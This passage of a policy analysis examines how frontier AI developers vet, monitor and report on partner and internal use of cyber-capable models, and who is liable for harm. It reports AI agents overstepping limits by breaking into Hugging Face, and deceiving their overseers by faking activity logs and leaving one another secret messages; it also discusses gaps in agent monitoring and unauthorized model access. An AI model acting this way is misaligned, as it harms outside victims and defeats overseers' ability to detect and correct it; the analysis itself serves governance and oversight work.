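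The companies also decide for themselves whether they have met a threshold. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, though a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the trust must also approve it if Anthropic's case depends heavily on comparing its risks with competitors'. The trust has only a consulting role when the board changes the policy.

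Companies sometimes report their own failures. Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses it found in a 2024 review, including a set of tests it finished three days late and others in which it didn't try hard enough to bring out a model's abilities. Disclosing these lapses is creditable, but it doesn't show outsiders what the company missed.

METR provided a stronger check in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR received a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected its findings. The review appeared on November 5, nearly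 four months after the date it assessed, so it could inform later decisions but not the models' original internal use.

OpenAI has started something similar, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside groups to assess its models and safeguards on site. OpenAI commits to less in its published framework, because it decides when a deployment warrants outside testing and has to arrange that testing only when it is "available and feasible".

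The policies also have less legal force than they appear to. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, but Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and handles legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU Code, and describes some practices in its main framework as going beyond the law. If a company breaks a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, it can argue that SB 53 doesn't cover that promise.

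### The case for flexible rules

Developers reply that nobody can write detailed rules for abilities that don't exist yet. Anthropic's experience supports this. Its first policy required tests every three months, and the company found that its teams were testing often rather than thoroughly. It later dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models because they were too rigid. It also argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace.

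These are good reasons to let companies change their tests and safeguards, but weaker reasons to leave the timing open. A company can commit to reviewing every major model before its staff use it widely, even if it doesn't yet know which tests it will need. Anthropic has shown that a first review can take a day. A company could also promise to publish its assessment when partners get access, redacting details that would help attackers.

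The argument about competitors supports common rules, and Anthropic largely accepts this. It writes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must justify their systems' safety and whether their arguments are good enough.

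## How are partners and employees vetted, restricted and monitored?

Developers check who a partner is, limit what it may do with the model and normally keep records of its use. In return, many partners have fewer requests blocked than the public does. This arrangement makes sense only if somebody monitors how partners use the model, but some privacy terms now let approved partners use it without the developer storing a record. Developers have published much less about how they supervise their own staff and agents.

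### Applying for access

Anthropic chose the first Project Glasswing partners itself. Organisations that want its Mythos models for security work now apply through a three-tier programme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

A bank that wants Mythos 5.2 for its in-house red team, for example, would apply for the middle tier, Red Team Access. An administrator submits a government photo ID and the bank's registration details. The bank names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It also has to show that the team has the relevant skills and that the bank runs a serious security programme, for example with a current certificate or a paid bug bounty scheme at least a year old. Anthropic aims to answer within two weeks, though high demand has slowed reviews. If it approves the bank, up to 75 people can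 use the model.

Anthropic relies on the bank's own statements for much of this. It can look up a certificate, but the bank only attests that it runs background checks, controls its employees' devices and uses phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic checks the administrator's identity, and the bank must ensure that the other 74 people meet the rules. The process is therefore better at keeping out fake companies than dishonest employees.

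The lowest tier, Defense Access, is far easier to get. Independent researchers can apply with a paid subscription, a photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to decide in two days. This tier also includes Mythos 5.2, with tighter safeguards than the higher tiers, so partners are now a much wider group than the companies that had Mythos Preview in April. The top tier, Specialized Access, is for teams of up to 25 that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

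In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members to the top tier without a new review for current models. It also gave general reasons for rejecting applicants. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

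Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on verifying who uses them. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lower level, Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals must pass a government ID check and, since September 1, log in with a hardware-backed passkey. Even Red customers need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, and OpenAI accepts programmatic requests to it only from approved IP addresses.

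Google DeepMind runs background checks on organisations that apply to its Fairwind Program, looking at their security history and record of ethical conduct. The program's terms cover Google's specialised cyber models. It isn't clear whether the vetted experts who had exclusive access to Gemini 4 Argon for 13 days went through the same checks.

### What partners may do

Anthropic bans some activities in every access tier, including denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service with traffic until it fails), extortion, and mass destruction of data or devices. The Defense Access tier covers tasks such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real, and the Red Team Access tier also covers writing exploits.

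By default, partners may use Mythos only on their own organisation's code and systems. A security firm that wants to use it for clients needs a separate approval for each service. The firm's staff can then run the model and hand over a report they have reviewed, but the client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products, under the same limits. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, which makes sense because those customers would get the model's abilities without being vetted.

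OpenAI allows a customer to give access only to its own personnel, for defensive and authorised work, according to the English contract terms on its Albanian-language application page, *Kërko akses të besuar për sigurinë kibernetike*. The customer must tell OpenAI immediately if it suspects that someone has misused its credentials. Extra terms for government users rule out offensive operations, such as breaking into a foreign network. Google allows Fairwind partners to give access only to their internal security teams and requires them to track each employee's use.

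These limits are sensible but hard to check from outside. Whether an intrusion test is legal depends on the system owner's permission, which the developer can't confirm from the prompts. A tester who strays from an approved system to an unapproved one may send much the same prompts.

Outsiders can read the standard terms, but not how developers apply them.

| Stage | Public | Known only to the parties |
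|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | Tiers, required evidence, general reasons for refusal | Most partners' names; decisions on particular applicants |
| **Contract** | Standard terms and banned uses | Negotiated terms; the original Glasswing agreements |
| **Monitoring** | Retention periods; broad categories of misuse | Which requests raised flags, and what the developer did about them |
| **Withdrawal** | The developer's right to end access | How often developers use it, and why |

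### Why trusted users face fewer blocks

A defender who finds a flaw often has to write a working attack to learn how serious it is, and an attacker wants the same code. A filter that checks only the request therefore tends to block both or neither. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. Vetting gives the developer information about the requester that the request doesn't contain.

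OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login system. With its normal filters, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. Removing the filters for Daybreak Blue users raised this only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and it completed 95.0%.

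In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's cookies, while the other versions refused. An authorised tester might need such a tool, but a thief could use it too, so the vetting has to justify the model's willingness to help. The 95% figure measures that willingness, not the quality of the answers.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept its detectors running but didn't let them block anything. The detectors are probe classifiers, small programs that read a model's internal activity for signs of a particular kind of request. In the model's system card, Anthropic sorts the requests they look for into three categories:

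- **Prohibited use:** almost never innocent, such as building a computer worm
- **High-risk dual use:** sometimes innocent but potentially very harmful, such as developing exploits
- **Dual use:** usually innocent, such as looking for vulnerabilities

For models on general release, Anthropic planned to block the first category and, in many or most cases, the second. It blocked none of the three for Glasswing partners, reasoning that the release was very limited and the users were trusted. The model could still refuse requests on its own, and Anthropic's usage policy still applied.

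The case for letting partners develop exploits is strong, since they can't do their work otherwise. The case for letting them develop worms is much weaker, because Anthropic itself says almost nobody has a good reason to need them. Blocking worm development would therefore have hindered defenders little. With monitoring alone, a partner's employee could have the harmful code before anyone at Anthropic reads the alert, so monitoring works by deterring misuse and limiting how long it lasts.

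Both companies have since become more selective, requiring more trust as their models become more capable. Anthropic now adjusts its cyber safeguards by tier, leaves its biology safeguards in place, and warns approved users that they may still run into blocks. OpenAI reduces refusals for Daybreak Blue users on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 models, for which customers need Daybreak Red.

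Fewer blocks also leave more room for the model's own mistakes. The model's listing on Microsoft's cloud, *Claude Mythos Preview (gated research preview)*, recommends "significantly increased caution" wherever the model could reach important systems without close human supervision. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a tool that reviews risky actions before an agent takes them, but as of August it did not require this.

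### Who can see what a partner does?

By default, Anthropic keeps every prompt and answer from its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. A partner's employee could ask for one harmless-looking piece of an attack each day. Automated systems check the stored data, and the verification programme normally requires that people can review what they flag.

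Monitoring is more complicated when partners use the models through cloud services. On Google's Agent Platform, a customer in the programme has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location it uses, which suggests that Anthropic wouldn't otherwise receive the data it needs. Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags. For now, Anthropic admits only those Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from data retention, which is odd because it means Anthropic can't review their flags by hand and doesn't keep their records either.

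The exemption, known as zero data retention, also matters outside Bedrock because Anthropic says eligible customers who already had it can keep it for Mythos 5.2. Such a customer can have reduced blocking without the stored history that was originally required in exchange. Anthropic can still run automatic checks on each request as it arrives, but these are the least able to catch an attack spread over several days.

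Anthropic intends to replace the exemption with a system described in its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans them for misuse and stolen logins. Flags go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. The company planned a broad launch for the autumn, but customers were still waiting for it in early December.

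Banks have good reasons to want this arrangement, because their prompts may contain legal advice or market-sensitive information that only certain people may read, and their own security teams are trained and cleared to handle it. It should work well against stolen logins or a single rogue employee, but it works badly if the people who receive the alerts are the ones misusing the model. A campaign spread across several companies could also be harder to spot if each company sees only its own alerts. The customer also has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

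OpenAI is trying to keep some safety monitoring for customers whose data it doesn't retain. Under its version of zero retention, described in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it discards prompts and answers after processing, and its staff can't review them. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. Customers who want both zero retention and GPT-6 Cyber must set up this system.

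| Arrangement | Developer | Cloud company | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's default** | Keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days; can review flags | Carries the traffic; may need the partner's consent to share data with Anthropic | Its own employee records |
| **Customer-held records (planned)** | Runs automatic detection; needs no human review | Stores the records in the partner's account | Controls the records and receives the flags |
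| **Anthropic's zero-retention exemption** | Checks requests as they arrive; stores none by default | Depends on its contract with the partner | Whatever it chooses to keep |
| **OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing** | A narrow safety signal, without the content | Depends on its contract with the partner | Whatever it chooses to keep |

The cloud column is the least certain. A cloud company generally needs account and billing records to run its service, but the developers' terms don't establish what else it logs or whether anyone there looks for misuse. If a partner, a cloud company and a developer each hold part of the record, an investigator may need records from all three to reconstruct an attack.

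### Losing access, and getting it without permission

A developer can cut off a partner's access to a hosted model immediately. Anthropic reserves the right to limit or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and treats serving customers without approval as grounds for removal. OpenAI can suspend a customer without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for security, and its published addendum doesn't require notice or an appeal. Such wide discretion is useful in an emergency, but it also gives partners a reason to avoid annoying the developer. Cutting off access also doesn't remove exploits the partner has already saved.

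Outside testers also depend on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose July test had exposed serious misbehaviour by Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported that Anthropic neither explained the decision nor linked it to that test. The reason may be innocent, but a developer has an obvious conflict of interest if it can drop its testers without explanation.

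The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a partner-only model began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by SiliconANGLE (2026), members of a private online forum gained access with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) added that they used leaked information about Anthropic's past practices to guess where to find the model. They reportedly used it regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access when Bloomberg published its report.

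Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the account is credible. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and said it had no sign that the activity had spread further.

If the report is accurate, vetting Glasswing partners more carefully would not have helped, because the unauthorized users got in through a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Classifiers that look for worms and exploits would also have missed people using the model for ordinary tasks. Catching them requires checking who is using the model and from where. Anthropic has since moved toward such checks. It makes Defense Access customers replace their API keys (the codes that let software use the model) every seven days, and from December 15 it will stop accepting these keys from them.

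### Employees and internal agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish detailed rules for partners but much less about their own staff. Employees can also have access to less restricted versions of the models. While developing Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic ran some of its tests on a "helpful only" version with no safeguards. Testers need such versions, but having them makes monitoring more important inside the company than outside it.

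Once staff had access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic collected their informal reports of odd behaviour and ran automated monitoring over records of its use. The system card calls this monitoring "offline" because it examined actions after the model had taken them. Such monitoring can reveal a pattern of bad behaviour in time to address it in the next version, but it can't stop an agent while it is deleting files.

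The controls used for partners don't work as well for internal AI agents. A cap of 75 users has little effect if each user can start hundreds of agents, and checking photo IDs doesn't help predict what an agent will do. The developer has to monitor the agents' actions, mostly with other AI systems.

In its October 2026 post *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, OpenAI says it now monitors every reinforcement-learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. This is an improvement, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an evaluation without such monitoring. But the capability threshold is a weakness. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in that evaluation, and OpenAI rated its cyber abilities below Astra's, so a similar model today could fall outside the commitment.

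*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026), a review OpenAI invited, reported gaps in the system the company was using in July to monitor its internal agents. When a partner uses a model, at least two organisations have some reason to notice misuse, but when a developer uses agents internally, the same company runs them, writes the monitoring rules and reads the alerts, unless it gives outsiders access.

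## Which incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast?

A developer whose monitoring catches a serious problem often has no duty to tell a regulator. California and New York mostly require a report only after someone has been hurt or the damage has reached a billion dollars. The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm, including cyberattacks, but may not apply to a model that only its developer uses. None of these laws normally requires a partner to report what a model did.

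| Rule | Reportable event | Who reports | Recipient | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | Critical safety incident | Any frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2027 |
| **RAISE Act** (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incident, defined identically | Any frontier developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having good reason to believe in it | Anonymised, combined information once a year, from 2028 |
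| **Urgent rule in both state laws** | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Any frontier developer | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours from discovery | No separate publication |
| **EU AI Act, Article 55** | Serious incident | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
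| **EU Code of Practice** | Serious incident, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Companies that signed the Code | The same | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No duty to publish |

New York's deadline is shorter and can start sooner. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours can begin when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A developer therefore can't delay its report by leaving its investigation unfinished.

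### What the state definitions leave out

The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident, and New York copied the list:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, "that results in death or bodily injury"
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage
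- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Anthropic would not have to tell California if a thief copied the weights of Mythos 5.2, unless the theft injured somebody or led to a catastrophe. Stolen access to a hosted model is even less likely to be reportable, because the thief never accesses the weights. The forum members who reportedly used Mythos Preview through a contractor's login would not have triggered a report.

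The definition of catastrophic risk leaves another gap that matters particularly for partners, because it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this excludes an attack directed by a person, however large. If a partner's employee used a model to shut down a payment network, the developer might owe no report even if the losses passed $1 billion.

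The 24-hour rule doesn't fill these gaps because it applies only to critical safety incidents that also threaten life. LawAI concludes that, except in cases of deception, someone will probably have been harmed before the rule applies, so it serves as a warning of further harm rather than of the first harm.

### The Code's graded deadlines

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and so is serious damage far below $1 billion. The Act sets no fixed deadline for general-purpose models, but the Code of Practice does:

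- **2 days** for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- **10 days** for a death
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental-rights law

Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It makes sense that a cyberattack requires a faster report than a death, because an attack can spread while the company investigates, and it often takes longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

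Reports under the Code also cover much more than reports to the states, including the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the root cause. California's form, which a developer could complete in a paragraph, covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

The Act itself doesn't list cyberattacks as serious incidents. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that it has to report a break-in only if the break-in causes one of the harms in the Act's definition.

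### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes the July 2026 break-in as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish. The break-in is a good test of these reporting rules because it caused damage but hurt nobody.

In California, the first three categories clearly don't apply, so whether the incident had to be reported depends on the deception category. The background paper for a legislative hearing on the incident, California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), left this category out of its summary of SB 53. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each element of the category and found all of them uncertain.

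The first condition is that the models deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's report in late August gave strong evidence that they had. According to Mission Local, it described agents leaving one another secret messages and faking parts of their own activity logs.

The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke its models into deceiving it, so this exclusion should not apply. Arnold and Llerena also think this element is arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the exclusion too broadly in taking it to cover the kind of test OpenAI was running.

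The hardest element is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that a break-in with limited financial damage and no injuries shows such an increase. The best reply is that the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and SB 53 doesn't specify how an incident could show that this risk had increased.

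Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at California's emergency office, told the hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". He said this before METR published its evidence of faked logs, so his answer carries less weight on the question of deception. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable, which is true but doesn't settle whether this one had to be reported.

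Even if the incident qualified, the deadline is uncertain. OpenAI connected the break-in to its models on July 20, which would have made a report due by August 4. But if the incident was the agents' deception, OpenAI may have discovered it in late May, when one of its teams saw signs of the agents' hidden notes and internet access. A report would then have been due in mid-June, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

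New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. If it had been, the same definition would have raised the same doubts, but a report would have been due by July 23, or in late May or early June if the early signs were enough for a reasonable belief. Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition, according to Arnold and Llerena.

**The European Union.** The break-in fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches well. If the Act applied, OpenAI, which signed the Code, would have had until July 25 to report it. OpenAI probably had to report the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on general release, if it was selling that model in Europe. Whether it also had to report the involvement of the unreleased model that did most of the damage depends on whether the Act covers internal models, which is unsettled.

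**Federal law.** No general federal rule on AI incidents required a report, and Anthropic's June commitment to report malicious activity didn't bind OpenAI. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

The state test is weak because a developer often has to investigate before it knows whether a model was deceptive or the risk had increased. Arnold and Llerena object that the law shouldn't require this information before a report is due, since reports are supposed to produce it. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI responded that it had published a technical report and notified affected organisations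 (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Some of these cases may have been trivial, but the state can't easily find out which under the present definition.

### If a partner had been running the model

If the New York bank from the earlier examples had been running the agents, and they had broken into Hugging Face when they were supposed to be testing the bank's own software, the developer would still be the company responsible for reporting under state law. Its duty covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to" its frontier models, whoever is using them.

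But the incident would be less likely to qualify, because the deception category covers only deception of the developer. It would not apply if the agents hid their work from the bank's security team but not from the developer's monitoring. The drafters considered users elsewhere, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades the control of "its frontier developer or user". The deception category omits users, so a partner could lose control of an agent without creating a reportable incident, unless the agent also deceived the developer or caused one of the listed harms.

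The developer might not learn of an incident either. California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's starts when the developer determines that one occurred or has enough facts to suspect it. A developer that stores none of a partner's prompts could remain unaware for months without missing a deadline. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025) quotes Governor Hochul's signing memo, which described letting a developer explain the limits of its knowledge when an unaffiliated company had modified its model. The reporting section of the final law contains no such provision, and the provision would not have covered incidents that a partner causes without modifying the model.

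The case for reporting the same break-in to the EU is stronger if a partner, rather than the developer, was running the model. A developer that supplies a European partner has probably placed the model on the market, so Article 55 applies and the Code's five-day deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The case for reporting to California, however, is weaker in that situation.

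### What the partner itself must report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require partners to report incidents. Partners may do so voluntarily, because California and New York must both accept reports from the public, but officials are only required to review reports from developers. Hugging Face, as the victim, could also have reported this way in California.

Under the EU AI Act, companies that use high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. That duty wouldn't normally cover a bank that uses AI to look for flaws in its software, because this isn't one of the Act's high-risk uses. Under the Code, developers should help users and other third parties report incidents, but the Code doesn't bind those users.

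The partner's main duty to report incidents to the developer comes from its contract. OpenAI's rule on reporting misused credentials may not cover an agent that attacks an outside company while properly logged in. A better clause would require the partner to notify the developer whenever an agent acts on an unauthorised target, with a deadline short enough for the developer to meet its own reporting deadline.

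Ordinary cybersecurity law applies whether or not AI was involved. Its duties mostly fall on the organisation whose data or systems were compromised:

- Under EU data protection law, an organisation generally has 72 hours to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.
- US banks must tell their federal regulator about the most serious computer-security incidents within 36 hours.
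- The EU's NIS2 directive requires important organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

If an agent exposed the bank's customer records, the bank might have to notify regulators and the customers. If the agent broke into Hugging Face instead, these duties would fall mainly on Hugging Face, which might not know whose agent it was. A breach notice doesn't have to explain what the model did or why its safeguards failed. If an intruder used a partner's login only to run the model, without taking personal data or disrupting the partner's systems, there might be no breach to report.

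### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person who can alert the authorities to a problem with an unreleased model. The model has no customers to complain about it, and outside evaluators see only what the developer allows. According to Mission Local, for example, METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed its security failures.

California employers may not retaliate against an employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, or to a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it. SB 53 creates new legal duties for developers, so this protection now also covers an employee who reports that a developer concealed a critical safety incident, misled the public about catastrophic risk or ignored its own safety framework.

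SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk even if the developer has broken no law. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with power to act, but not reports to journalists.

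The whistleblower chapter has its own, slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. It includes unauthorised access to model weights even if the only harm is property loss. LawAI argues that this could make anyone working on information security a covered employee, though a court might limit the group to a small safety team.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The person who reported a concern gets monthly updates, and officers and directors see the reports and responses every quarter, except for reports in which they are accused. This could have helped OpenAI's leaders recognise the early signs in May.

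An engineer who saw those signs would have had a harder time reporting them to the state. If the law didn't require OpenAI to report the activity, failing to report it wasn't a violation. The engineer would then have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken another rule, such as its framework, or that a few agents' hidden notes pointed to a danger on the scale of 50 deaths. LawAI worries that such a high and uncertain threshold will discourage people from speaking up. Employees need only good faith to use the internal channel, but those who don't meet the stricter standard may have no claim under SB 53 if the developer identifies and punishes them.

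Contractors and outside evaluators don't get these protections, although they often do the testing that reveals problems. A partner's employees aren't covered employees either. Those who work in California could rely on the general law to report a violation, but not a danger that breaks no law.

The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, far below SB 53's $1 million maximum for other violations. An employee's lawsuit is a stronger deterrent. If an employee shows that their report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can also order temporary relief and make the developer pay the employee's legal fees.

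New York dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less than it would in California because, as LawAI notes, New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial danger to public health or safety, even if it threatens only one person.

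## Who is liable if a partner-only model causes harm?

Victims would mostly have to rely on ordinary law about negligence, defective products and computer intrusion, because the AI safety laws do not let them sue. Ordinary law applies whether or not a model is public, but it protects some victims much better than others. A person injured by a model has several possible claims, while a company that loses only money or data may have to prove that somebody knew about the intrusion, which is hard when an AI agent acted by itself.

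### Fines and compensation

When a company is fined for breaking a rule, the money goes to the state rather than to the victim. SB 53 lets only California's Attorney General sue for its penalties, and the RAISE Act likewise relies on state enforcement. The EU AI Act lets people complain to the authorities but gives them no right to damages. If a developer skipped a test it had promised and its model then shut down a hospital, none of these laws would require it to compensate the hospital.

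A violation can still help a victim who sues under another law. California courts can presume that a company was careless if it violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, and the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury. A developer would argue that SB 53 is mostly about publishing documents and preventing catastrophes. That argument is fairly strong if the developer's only violation was publishing a report late, but weaker if it ignored a safeguard that its framework required.

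### A partner's employee attacks a hospital

In the earlier example, a Californian developer supplies a model to a New York bank. Suppose one of the bank's engineers uses the model to break into a Californian hospital and demand a ransom. The attack costs the hospital $20 million in repairs and lost income, and a delayed operation leaves a patient disabled. Suppose also that Californian law applies.

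The engineer is the easiest person to sue but probably can't pay the damages. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue anyone who intentionally accessed their computers without authorisation, generally if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. An engineer who planned the attack clearly acted intentionally.

The bank must normally pay for wrongs its employees commit as part of their jobs, but extortion isn't part of this engineer's job. The hospital would therefore need to show that the bank itself was careless, for example by ignoring alerts about the engineer's prompts.

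To win a negligence claim against the developer, the hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, was careless, and caused its loss. The developer would argue that it has no general duty to stop other people's crimes, and that the engineer's decision was the real cause. The hospital could answer that a foreseeable crime doesn't excuse the developer, and that the developer restricted the model because it foresaw such attacks.

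Liability would depend heavily on how the developer supervised its partners. Anthropic considered requests to build computer worms almost never innocent, yet it blocked none of them for the first Glasswing partners. If the engineer had built a worm because the developer had a similar policy, the failure to block the request would be good evidence of carelessness. The hospital would also have to show that blocking it would have prevented the attack, which would be difficult if the engineer could have built the worm with a public model.

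The hospital couldn't sue the developer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely for the model's poor safeguards, because the act bars civil claims for negligent design of software.

Liability also depends on the kind of loss. The patient can seek compensation for an injury, but negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. In 2019, for example, the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. The hospital would have to argue that it suffered property damage, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts.

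### An agent exceeds the bank's instructions

Suppose the bank tells an agent to test only the bank's own software, and the agent breaks into the hospital's computers to get a password. A claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would probably fail because nobody at the bank or the developer intended the break-in. A model is not a legal person, so the hospital would need to show the required intent through something a person or company did.

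Under a Californian law in force since January 2026, a company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This rule covers both the developer and the bank, but they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or was the other company's fault. The hospital also still has to prove carelessness or knowledge where the law requires it.

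Negligence is the more promising claim. The bank may have been careless if it gave the agent open internet access or ignored the developer's warnings. The developer may have been careless if it supplied a model that it knew often exceeded its instructions. Anthropic's tests would be relevant, since Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions in some replays of the Mythos 5 incident. A developer that tests thoroughly and publishes the results creates evidence against itself, which gives it a reason not to do either. A court could also find a developer careless for not testing, but the victim would have less evidence.

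Under US product liability law, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the seller was careless. The law doesn't require a sale to the general public. It also protects bystanders, so the patient wouldn't need to be a customer.

Courts have not settled whether a hosted model is a product or a service. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the design of its app. Florida's Attorney General has since included a strict liability claim in a lawsuit over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land (2026). Both cases concern consumer chatbots, so a developer could argue that a model it configures for one bank is closer to a professional service. Even if that argument failed, product liability would help the patient more than the hospital, because it also generally excludes purely financial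 losses.

Both claimants would also need to trace the break-in to the agent. American courts can order the bank, the developer and the cloud company to hand over any records they kept. But if the partner has zero data retention and stores little itself, the victim may be unable to show what the agent was told to do.

### A developer's own agent breaks in

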